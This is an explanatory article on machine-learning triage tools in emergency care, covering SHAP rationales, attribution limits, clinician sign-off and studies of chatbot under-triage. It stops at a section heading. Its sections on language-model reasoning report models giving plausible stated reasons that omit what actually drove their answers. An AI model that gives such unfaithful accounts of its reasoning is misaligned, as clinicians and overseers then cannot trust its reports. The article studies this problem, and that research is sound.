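# Explanation Logs and Clinician Sign-off for Opaque Triage AI

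## Triage AI and the two safeguards: background

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments, ambulance call centres and general practices all do it because more people ask for help at once than staff can see. In all three settings, software now estimates how ill a patient is likely to be and recommends a priority, which a nurse, call handler or doctor accepts or rejects. Many of these programs use machine learning, which derives rules from the records of past patients, and staff often cannot tell how a program reached its recommendation. Proposals for using such programs safely commonly rely on two safeguards: a recorded explanation for each recommendation and a named clinician who makes the decision.

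### How triage works

In an emergency department, a nurse usually triages patients before a doctor sees them. *Ensuring a safe and effective triage process for patients and triage staff*, a British teaching article, gives the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's standard that triage should start within 15 minutes of arrival and take no more than five. The nurse asks what is wrong, looks at the patient, takes vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and assigns an acuity level, the urgency category that determines who goes next.

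Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts their share at 94% and sets out four questions, which the nurse takes in order:

- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, the level is 1.
- Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
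- How many kinds of resource will the patient need, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.
- Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level, though none of them changes it automatically.

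Much of this depends on judgement, especially the second question. The index also sets no waiting times, unlike the Australasian scale. The *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* from ACEM, the region's college of emergency physicians, states that patients should wait at most 10 minutes in category 2 and 30 minutes in category 3.

Nurses under-triage patients when they assign a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and over-triage them when they assign a more urgent one. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated how often each happens by comparing the level patients received with their later treatment, using 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They classed 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. Nurses had put 61.4% of all patients at level 3, which does little to sort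 them. Only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention had received level 1 or 2. This standard is harsh because it relies on information nurses didn't have at triage, and the visits predate the current version 5 of the index. Even so, a third is a large share of the sickest patients to place at level 3 or below.

The harm from under-triage depends on the illness. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined three emergencies in which a short delay can matter. Among patients with bleeding around the brain who received blood-pressure medicine, the order came 33.3 minutes later for those who were under-triaged. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, the under-triaged had their beta-blocker ordered 17.6 minutes later and were admitted or transferred 64 minutes later. For one type of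 heart attack, the triage level made almost no difference, probably because a protocol at these hospitals has triage nurses get a heart tracing done within minutes whatever the level. Over-triage does less harm to the patient concerned, but it fills beds and occupies staff that a sicker patient may need.

### What the tools put out

Triage AI includes software with quite different outputs. Acuity tools for emergency departments recommend a level, on a scale such as the Emergency Severity Index, when the nurse would assign one. Imaging tools analyse each new scan for signs of conditions such as a brain bleed and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist. Deterioration alerts monitor patients already under care, recalculating their risk as new vital signs and laboratory results come in and raising an alarm when it passes a limit. Amiot and Potier (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence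 (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, report that some emergency departments have tested models of this kind for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models showed promise in getting antibiotics to patients sooner, but results varied between populations.

Other tools are used before the patient reaches a hospital. Call-centre software helps call handlers decide how fast an ambulance should go. *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients* (Miles, Turner and colleagues, 2020) reviews models for ambulance callers alongside models for emergency arrivals, a reasonable grouping because little is yet known about the patient in either case. In general practice, the patient fills in an online form and the software recommends where to seek care and how soon. *Patients’ self-triage for unscheduled urgent care* reports that a Belgian platform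 of this kind, which sorts people between emergency and primary care, under-triaged 9.2% of 750 cases and over-triaged 22.4%. Over-triage is typically more common than under-triage in tools that patients use by themselves.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can fill several of these roles because they accept ordinary text. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* tested them in two roles, one with symptoms alone, as a member of the public might type them, and one with the first clinical measurements added. Such models can give fluent reasons for the triage level they produce, but Amiot and Potier warn that this fluency is a hazard because false statements sound as convincing as true ones.

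### From vital signs to a level

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman walks into an emergency department after three days of growing breathlessness. She speaks in full sentences and has no chest pain. Her pulse is 104, her breathing rate 22, and her oxygen saturation 94%, and her record lists heart failure. The nurse expects her to need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which count as two resources and make her a level 3. Her pulse and breathing rate are both high enough to warrant reassessment. The nurse reassesses her, attributes the readings to the walk from the car park, and keeps her at level 3.

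The department also has an acuity tool. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical one works. This is a vendor-side account, as the author list includes staff of the medical-technology companies Danaher and Radiometer. The tool takes in the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems, which the nurse has just recorded. From these, models fitted to the particular hospital calculate the probability of critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), of emergency surgery, and of any admission to hospital.

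The tool then uses thresholds to turn the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set limit, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the tool puts the hypothetical woman's risk of critical care at 9%, of surgery at 1% and of admission at 62%, and the limit for level 2 is a 6% risk of critical care. Her risk of critical care exceeds that limit, so the tool recommends level 2 and her probability of admission doesn't affect the result. If the hospital had set the limit at 10%, the same predictions would have put her at level 3, in agreement with the nurse, so their disagreement comes partly from the hospital's choice of limit.

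The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a few words on which inputs drove it. The tool derives those words from SHAP values, which represent each input's share of the prediction. The nurse can still assign another level.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (October 2026), pooled four studies of critical illness in adult emergency patients and found that such predictions had an AUC of 0.874. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to one who did not; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies. The reviewers expect an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922 in a new setting. These are good figures, but the AUC measures only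 how well a tool ranks patients. It doesn't measure how many sick patients the tool misses at the threshold a hospital uses, or whether the risks are calibrated, meaning that about 9 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 9% go on to need critical care. If the true figure for patients like the breathless woman were 4 in 100, she would belong below the limit, and the AUC could be just as high. The reviewers found reporting on both points incomplete, and rated only one of 14 prediction-model studies as having a low risk of bias. Using assumed thresholds and rates of illness, they project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. The four pooled studies date from 2018 to 2021, so the result is weak evidence about today's language models.

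### Why the nurse cannot see inside

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose user cannot inspect or follow how it gets from input to output. People usually attribute this opacity to complexity. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) compares four kinds of model trained on the same routine triage data. One of them, Lasso regression, amounts to a weighted sum with the less useful inputs dropped, and a reader could check its result with a calculator. Another, a random forest, combines the results of a large number of decision trees, which nobody reads through in full. The more complex kinds are attractive because they can fit relationships that a plain weighted sum misses, such as a pulse that is alarming when it is either very slow or very fast.

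Trade secrecy can make a triage model opaque. If the vendor withholds the weights, the thresholds or the training data, even a weighted sum is a black box to the hospital.

Time pressure also limits what a nurse can learn about a tool, so in practice a fully published model with excellent documentation is as closed as any other. A nurse with five minutes for the whole assessment has perhaps a few seconds for the tool, and may be interrupted even then. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and saw interruptions in 57% of them. Two times in three, the nurse stopped the assessment to deal with the interruption.

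A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Computed explanations such as SHAP values address complexity, and a contract or law can require a vendor to disclose information. Neither gives the nurse more time, and a longer explanation takes more time to read.

### The explanation log and sign-off

An explanation log stores, for each recommendation, what the model received, produced and showed, and what the clinician did. Sign-off is a named clinician's recorded decision to accept or override the recommendation. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation. Amiot and Potier ask for much the same things in other words: reasons that staff can understand immediately, a structured way to override, and written explanations for critical decisions prompted by an AI. Recording reasons is an older practice than the software, and in its handbook the Emergency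 Nurses Association already expects a nurse who changes a waiting patient's level to document what changed in the patient's condition, why the level changed and what the nurse then did.

An explanation can have two purposes here. The rationale, meaning the reasons shown for one recommendation, helps the nurse decide now, so it has to be readable at a glance. The other purpose is to let somebody reconstruct the decision later. Suppose the nurse overrides the tool and keeps the breathless woman at level 3, and the woman collapses in the waiting room two hours later. An investigator will want to know which version of the model was running, what oxygen reading it received, what the threshold was and what the screen displayed. A line such as "raised by: breathing rate, heart failure" contains almost none of that information, while a record containing all of it would have been useless to the nurse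 at the desk. A hospital can therefore serve either purpose well and the other badly.

Sign-off assumes that the clinician would notice a bad recommendation. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence should prompt doubt. A nurse who accepts level 2 for the breathless woman corrects an under-triage if the recommendation is right, but pushes another patient back in the queue if it is wrong. In either case the record will contain a name, a time and the word "accepted", whether the nurse recounted the woman's breaths or simply clicked.

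Three questions remain: what a clinician needs to know before accepting an opaque model's recommendation, what an explanation log should contain, and whether sign-off is a real check or a formality.

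## What a computed rationale reveals about an opaque model

When an acuity tool puts the breathless woman at level 2 and displays "raised by: breathing rate, heart failure", that line comes from a second calculation that software runs on the model after the prediction, though a nurse will probably read it as the tool's reason. With a language model, the rationale is more generated text. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually drove the model's output. An unfaithful rationale can still make good medical sense, and its wording doesn't reveal that it is unfaithful. Researchers therefore test rationales by intervention. They change an input, a stated reason or the model itself, and check whether the output or the rationale changes as it should.

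### SHAP values

The SHAP values behind the acuity tool's line rest on a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the winnings are the gap between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk, and the members are the inputs. An input's credit is the average amount by which it raises the prediction when it joins the other inputs, taken over every order in which they could join:

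$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the full set of n inputs, S is any group of them that excludes input i, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

A hypothetical model has two inputs, heart rate and oxygen saturation. For a typical patient, with a heart rate of 80 and a saturation of 97%, it predicts a 5% risk of critical care, which serves as the baseline. A new patient has a heart rate of 120 and a saturation of 90%. The model predicts a 9% risk from her heart rate and a typical saturation, 11% from her saturation and a typical heart rate, and 20% from both of her readings.

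| Order of joining | Credit to heart rate | Credit to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first | 9 − 5 = 4 points | 20 − 9 = 11 points |
| Saturation first | 20 − 11 = 9 points | 11 − 5 = 6 points |
| Average | 6.5 points | 8.5 points |

The credits sum to 15 points, the full increase from 5% to 20%. On their own, the inputs add only 4 and 6 points. The other 5 come from combining the inputs, and the rule splits them equally between the two.

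A model can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 23 inputs, each one can be combined with more than four million different groups of the others, so the software has to approximate.

The software sorts the credits, keeps the largest few and puts their names into a template to produce a sentence such as "Risk raised by low oxygen saturation and fast heart rate." This sentence omits the sizes of the credits, the combination effect, the inputs that lowered the risk and the limit used to convert the risk into a level. Even the full list of credits can mislead. Suppose the limit for level 2 is 10%, and the nurse suspects that the finger probe has slipped and the true saturation is 97%. Subtracting saturation's 8.5 points from the predicted 20%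 leaves 11.5%, so she would expect the patient to stay at level 2. But the model predicts 9% for a normal saturation, which is below the limit.

Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) present such rationales for real patients in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*. They trained models on 620,729 visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments and tested them on 183,789 later visits. For a 79-year-old with shortness of breath and an oxygen saturation of 89%, the best model predicted an 85% chance of admission. The factors that contributed most were saturation, age, the complaint and the lower blood-pressure reading, which is much the same list a doctor might have given.

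Another of their examples describes a normal reading as abnormal. For a 97-year-old, they list an "elevated respiratory rate (16)" among the main contributors. In the test data, the median was 16 breaths a minute for admitted patients and 18 for those sent home, and under the Emergency Severity Index, a respiratory rate prompts nurses to reconsider the triage level only above 20. The model did raise its prediction on that input, but the word "elevated" was added by a person. A template that turns every positive credit into "high" or "low" would make the same mistake automatically.

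Across all patients, the Emergency Severity Index level that the nurse had just assigned influenced the Mayo model more than any other input. A rationale that lists "triage level 2" first therefore repeats the nurse's own judgement, and she could easily mistake it for independent support.

None of these credits shows a cause in the patient. Of the patients in the Mayo training data who were later admitted, 30.2% had come by ambulance, against 11.0% of those sent home. That difference helps a model predict admission, but a patient who takes a taxi instead is no less ill. The inputs even included which of the three hospitals the patient attended. If the nurse gives oxygen and the saturation climbs from 90% to 97%, the invented model's prediction drops from 20% to 9%, although the patient's lungs are as bad as before. A SHAP value describes how the model uses a pattern in past records, and Brown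 and colleagues warn against reading it causally. It also doesn't show that the prediction is accurate. Their best model overestimated the chance of admission until they recalibrated it, and the credits would still have added up to the inflated figures.

### Limits that better software cannot remove

Attribution, the general name for dividing a prediction among its inputs, has some mathematical faults. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits sum to the whole gap between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if the credits for two models added together are the sums of their separate credits. The paper proves that for moderately flexible models, including neural networks, any such method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how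 the model behaves.

The invented patient illustrates why. Her SHAP values depend on the model's output at two saturations, 90% and the reference value of 97%. Two models that agree at those points get the same SHAP values, however much they differ elsewhere. If her saturation falls to 89%, one may raise the risk sharply and the other may lower it, and the nurse can't tell from the 8.5 points which model she has. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it happens to most patients, and a plain weighted sum is too rigid to behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that once someone has chosen a specific question, running the model repeatedly can answer it better than many of the complex methods. For example, the nurse can find out what the model does at 89% by entering 89%.

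A later result concerns collinear inputs, which carry overlapping information, such as the upper and lower blood-pressure readings. Depending on how training goes, a model may rely more on one or the other, with almost no effect on its predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its experiments, retraining a model from a different random starting point changed which input had the largest SHAP value in 68% of 77 public datasets. The rate for any one triage tool could be quite different. For a 76-year-old in the Mayo study, the lower blood-pressure reading was among the most influential inputs, and a retrained model might well have put the upper one there instead. Each rationale would be faithful to its own model, but a nurse who saw the "reason" change after a software update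 would have learned nothing new about the patient.

Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. They found that popular methods often gave different top inputs for the same prediction, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. For the two-input patient, a method that measures what each input adds by itself credits heart rate with 4 points and saturation with 6. A method that measures how far the prediction falls when each input is removed gives 9 and 11, and SHAP gives 6.5 and 8.5. All of these numbers are correct because each method measures something different, but a display that reads "main drivers" doesn't show the nurse which measure the vendor chose.

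### Heat maps, past patients and counterfactuals

Imaging tools often present a rationale as a heat map, a copy of the scan with colour over the areas that most affected the result. The software may calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would shift the output, or it may cover small areas in turn and rerun the model. Either way, the map shows little beyond location. A radiologist can't tell from a bright patch on a head scan whether the model responded to blood, a harmless calcium deposit or a streak left by the scanner.

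In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned. A map that depends on that learning should degrade too. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same picture because they largely trace the edges in the image. Those methods are no use for explaining a model, however sensible their maps look. Even a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow. The theorem of 2022 also covers Integrated Gradients, a method used to make heat maps, so a pass is now somewhat less reassuring.

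A tool can also show the nurse similar past patients and their outcomes. People find this natural, and the nurse can compare those cases with the patient in front of her. The cases don't show why the software counts those patients as similar. Two 67-year-old women with the same pulse and complaint may differ in the one respect that matters, perhaps something nobody recorded. If the software retrieves the cases separately, after the model has made its prediction, they are illustrations and may not have influenced it.

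*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* describes a closer link between the explanation and the model's decision. Its language model receives retrieved past cases and sections of a triage guideline. It produces one provisional category from a risk assessment, one from the guideline and one from the cases, then reconciles them and outputs a statement of which source carried the most weight. The cases are inputs to the model, but the statement about their weight is still generated text. Only an experiment, such as swapping the cases for others, would show whether it is true.

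Past triage levels also include errors. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a finding that Black male patients were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than white female patients in ordinary practice. A tool that shows the levels earlier patients received, but not how they fared, can present such a pattern as precedent.

A counterfactual rationale states what change to the inputs would have altered the recommendation, such as "had saturation been 97%, the level would be 3." The software finds this change by rerunning the model with other values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach. Of all the computed rationales, it has the strongest claim to being faithful, because the model actually produced the result described. A counterfactual rationale would have given the nurse with the slipped probe the right answer.

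A weakness of counterfactual explanations is that the screen has room for only one or two, while the same patient may have a dozen true ones, involving her pulse, her age or the wording of her complaint. Some describe patients who could hardly exist, such as somebody with a perfect saturation and every other sign of failing lungs, and the model's output for such a patient may be meaningless. Clinicians may also misread a counterfactual as a causal claim. One about oxygen saturation doesn't mean that raising the saturation with oxygen would make it safe to assign the patient to level 3.

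### Models simple enough to read

With a readable model, the reader doesn't have to trust a second calculation to explain the result. For example, a points score might give two points for an oxygen saturation below 92%, one for a pulse above 100 and one for age over 65, with three points making level 2. The reader can add up the score and see what would change it and what it leaves out. The rules are the same for every patient, so an expert can review them all before the tool goes into use.

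Caruana and colleagues described the classic case of this in 2015. Researchers had earlier trained models to predict death from pneumonia, and one readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A tool that used the rule to decide who could wait would have been dangerous. Doctors spotted the rule because they could read it, and the team had to assume that its more accurate neural network had learned the same thing without anyone being able to see it. The rule also shows that a readable model is no more causal than an opaque one, although people can find its mistakes more easily.

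Readable models may be less accurate than opaque ones, although the difference is easy to overstate. In the Mayo study, logistic regression, a form of weighted sum, had an AUC of 0.802 against 0.870 for the best opaque model. It identified 72.9% of the patients who were later admitted, against 79.0%, a gap that matters in a busy department. But Brown and colleagues did little to tune the simpler model and entered categories such as the presenting complaint as code numbers, which makes a weighted sum treat complaint 12 as twice complaint 6. A carefully built readable model would probably have come closer. Hospitals can ask a vendor to compare its opaque model with such a model before they accept that an opaque model with a computed rationale is the only choice.

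### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can produce a paragraph of reasons on request, and many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the text from which the model generates its answer, and they often improve the answer, but they don't necessarily record how the model reached it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) adds that users often don't see the steps, only a summary by a smaller model or a status label such as "evaluating".

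Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its answer. They planted irrelevant features in their prompts, for instance by making "A" the right answer in every worked example, and the models drifted towards "A" while giving reasons that never mentioned the pattern. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts that Arcuschin and colleagues, in 2025, also found after-the-fact rationalisation with realistic prompts and no planted bias, at rates that varied widely between commercial models.

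*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) later tested three leading commercial models on medical reasoning by removing elements of the stated reasoning, reordering the answer options and planting cues. It found systematic unfaithfulness, with weaknesses that differed between models. In the removal test, researchers delete the reasoning steps one at a time and count a step as causal only if the answer changes without it. If a model's rationale cites a low sodium level but the answer stays the same when that step is removed, the sodium level may not have influenced the answer.

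Removal tests can make a triage model look less faithful than it is, because patients often have more than one sufficient reason for a level. A man who is confused and has an oxygen saturation of 85% belongs at level 2 for either reason, so deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used both. Deleting reasons in pairs as well as one at a time would help to distinguish redundant reasons from rationalisations.

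Agreement between answers is no substitute for these tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated several models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination and found that consistent answers, and consensus, could hide divergent or after-the-fact reasoning. A hospital that asks a model the same question five times and gets level 3 each time has learned only that the answer is stable. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that a rationale can be complete and medically correct even if it did not produce the answer, so grading its contents against a checklist can't detect the fault. Most of this evidence comes from examination questions with one right option, and triage notes are shorter and messier, so the rates may not carry over, but there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

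### Danger signs in the explanation, waiting in the advice

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported a simpler failure, which a reader could see in the text, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*. In January 2026, they tested OpenAI's health tool for the public on 60 patient descriptions they had written, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as lack of insurance stood in the way of care. The tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

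Four descriptions were unambiguous emergencies. Two were of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, each with and without test results. The tool under-triaged these emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. In one asthma response, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you’re not ventilating well" but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, on the grounds that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. When it under-triaged ketoacidosis, it recognised the condition as "early" or "mild" and recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes a frequent pattern in which the tool recognised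 dangerous findings in its explanations but still reassured the patient.

The stated reasons therefore contradicted the advice medically, though not in strict logic. Each explanation also gave a reason for the milder advice despite the danger sign, usually that the patient could still speak in full sentences or keep down sips of fluid. The order of the output doesn't explain the mismatch. The prompt printed in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* has the model write the explanation before the triage letter, so the danger sign was already in the text when the model generated the letter.

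In the ketoacidosis case with test results, the tool gave plausible explanations for both emergency care and waiting, based on the same clinical facts. When it sent the patient to the emergency department, it described the condition as one that "can progress quickly". In several responses that advised waiting, it cited the same patient's normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. The tool under-triaged four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient. Groups of eight are far too small to show an effect of race, and the study's overall test found no significant effect.

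The figure of 33 in 64 should be read with caution. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 released descriptions through six other models. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17% of responses. In free text they did so in 50%, although every one of those responses recommended being seen the same day, an option the scale has no letter for. In a separate experiment with a similar asthma case, free text instead reduced under-triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

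That experiment shows that the required form of the answer can change the recommendation, and that neither form is reliably safer. The letters and the prose came from separate responses, so it doesn't show a model contradicting itself within one answer. Triage software always requires a level, so the format can influence its recommendation too, and clinicians won't find that influence described in a paragraph of reasons.

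Such paragraphs also tend to omit how errors are weighed. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), which reuses the *Nature Medicine* cases, divides a triage decision into the probability that the patient needs emergency care and a judgement about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. Suppose a model puts the probability at 20%. If a miss counts as three times as bad, the patient should seek emergency care only when the probability exceeds 1 in 4, so the advice is to wait. If a miss counts as 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 20 and she should go at once. Her rising carbon dioxide is the same in both cases. An explanation confined to clinical findings can therefore be accurate and still leave out the assumption that decided the recommendation, which may be part of what went wrong with the asthma patient. Asking the model for the risk and the recommendation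 in separate queries, as the paper does, makes it possible to study the hidden weighting.

Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons for their outputs should be actively discouraged. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, and it goes too far for clinical use. An emergency nurse who reads "not ventilating well" next to advice to wait can reject the advice, whereas the letter C alone would give her no grounds to. A patient at home, for whom OpenAI built the tool, is much less able to judge the reason. Generated reasons are useful as claims about the patient when the reader can check them against the chart. Finding out whether they also describe how the model reached its output takes testing that no reader can do at the desk.

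### One detail in the record

A serious flaw can also stay hidden when a rationale passes every check a nurse could make. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center reported one in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to pair patients with similar severity on arrival. Three open language models then chose which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. With neutral records, all three did well above chance.

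*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the researchers then ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail added to the records. Only one patient in each pair had got worse, so a model that switched its choice away from that patient made a harmful error. Labelling that patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused this error in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and did harm in every model and dataset. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies caused it in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results among the combinations tested, and the effect varied considerably by model.

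Adding race, language or insurance status produced no consistent harmful shift. This is reassuring, and it also suggests that the reversals weren't simply the effect of adding a few words to a close case.

Stigmatising phrases also counted against patients more than neutral ones did in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some pairs differ in more than tone, though. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe different medical situations, so the gap between them reflects clinical facts as well as stigma. The direction of the gap is still hard to defend, because injecting heroin that day gives little reason to see a patient later.

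Suppose a hospital had such a model and displayed a rationale with each recommendation. A patient labeled a frequent visitor arrives with abdominal pain, and the model puts her risk at 5.5%, just under the 6% threshold for level 2. Without the label, it would have been 6.5%. The rationale accurately lists the largest influences, perhaps her age and pulse on one side and her normal saturation on the other. It omits the label because a one-point effect is too small to make the list, even though that point decided her level. A rationale written as generated text may also omit the label, just as the explanations in Turpin's experiment omitted the planted patterns. If it does mention the label, a phrase like "multiple recent visits for similar symptoms" sounds like clinical experience, and a nurse who shares the prejudice has no reason to object.

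The deeper difficulty is that the flaw is the difference between the output this patient received and the one she would have received with another word in her record. A per-patient rationale ordinarily describes only the first output. A counterfactual rationale could expose the difference, but only if the software varied that word, and most people would design it to vary vital signs. Even then, a single reversal proves little, because a frequent visitor might really be at lower risk. It took thousands of pairs with known outcomes to show that the models were moving the wrong patients back.

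The *Nature Medicine* study had a similar result. One test case described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The tool displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests. Nobody reading a single response would have guessed that normal blood results had removed the banner. One of the explanations included the correct statement that the laboratory results were normal and didn't suggest a medical cause for the thoughts.

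This kind of counterfactual testing doesn't require access to the model's workings. A hospital can take a few thousand past records with known outcomes, change one detail in each, run both versions, and count how often the change reverses the model's decision to the disadvantage of a patient who later deteriorated. The hospital must have kept the original inputs, and someone must first think of the detail to change. The frequent-visitor label was an obvious detail to test because emergency staff have long had a dismissive name for such patients. The effect of a normal blood test on a suicide warning was not obvious, and the researchers found it only because they had written every case both ways.

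## What a clinician needs to know: the arguments and what clinicians say

A nurse could use a tool for years without learning that it moves frequent visitors back in the queue, because the error shows up only across thousands of paired records. Someone else has to check for such faults before the tool goes live. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about what the nurse still needs to know, mainly whether she needs an explanation of each recommendation before she can properly accept it.

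*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) separates three worries that are often conflated in this dispute. A clinician who can't follow a model's reasoning may lack justification for accepting its output, may be unable to detect bias in it, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. The paper calls the third worry the reconciliation problem. A remedy for one worry may not address the others. For instance, accuracy figures might justify accepting most recommendations without helping the clinician judge one that looks wrong.

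### The case for reliability

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard of explanation that critics now set for AI. Doctors gave patients aspirin for generations before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London thinks hospitals should treat a model much like a drug, testing it against current practice for a stated task and then using it only for that task. If the opaque model proves more accurate, choosing a simpler one because it is easier to understand means missing patients whom the opaque model would have found.

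Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a person has good reason to believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of that can come from checking the software against known answers and real data, testing whether its results survive changes in the model's assumptions, its record of success and failure elsewhere, and expert judgement. None of this requires seeing inside the model. They also argue that explanation software doesn't solve the problem, because the user then has to trust a second program that she can't inspect either. This objection is fair for heat maps and generated text, but less so for a counterfactual, which comes from the model itself.

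The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy depends on the local patients and records and the limits the hospital sets. Durán and Jongsma accept this and note that the cancer-treatment program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. The bias ratings in the review by Ashour and colleagues also suggest that few triage models have evidence of the quality regulators expect for a drug.

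The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a harder case for the reliability side. It would have passed a test on past records, since patients with asthma really had died less often. London answers that the model was right about who dies under usual care, the question its data could answer, and that the fault lay in using it for a different question. A trial that used the model to decide who can wait would have exposed the problem, but only by making patients with asthma wait. Doctors found the problem by reading the rule, without endangering anyone. Validation is still the better guide to how often a model errs, but reading a model can sometimes catch an error that validation would catch too late or not at all.

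Even Durán and Jongsma call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for acting. In their example, a reliable algorithm predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would start antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues discussed this gap between justified belief and justified action in a 2021 reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They found some of the argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Triage tools make the gap easy to overlook because they present the prediction and the action as one thing. A nurse may have excellent reasons to believe that the breathless woman's risk is 9% without knowing why the hospital sets the threshold for level 2 at 6%.

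### What accuracy figures mean at the desk

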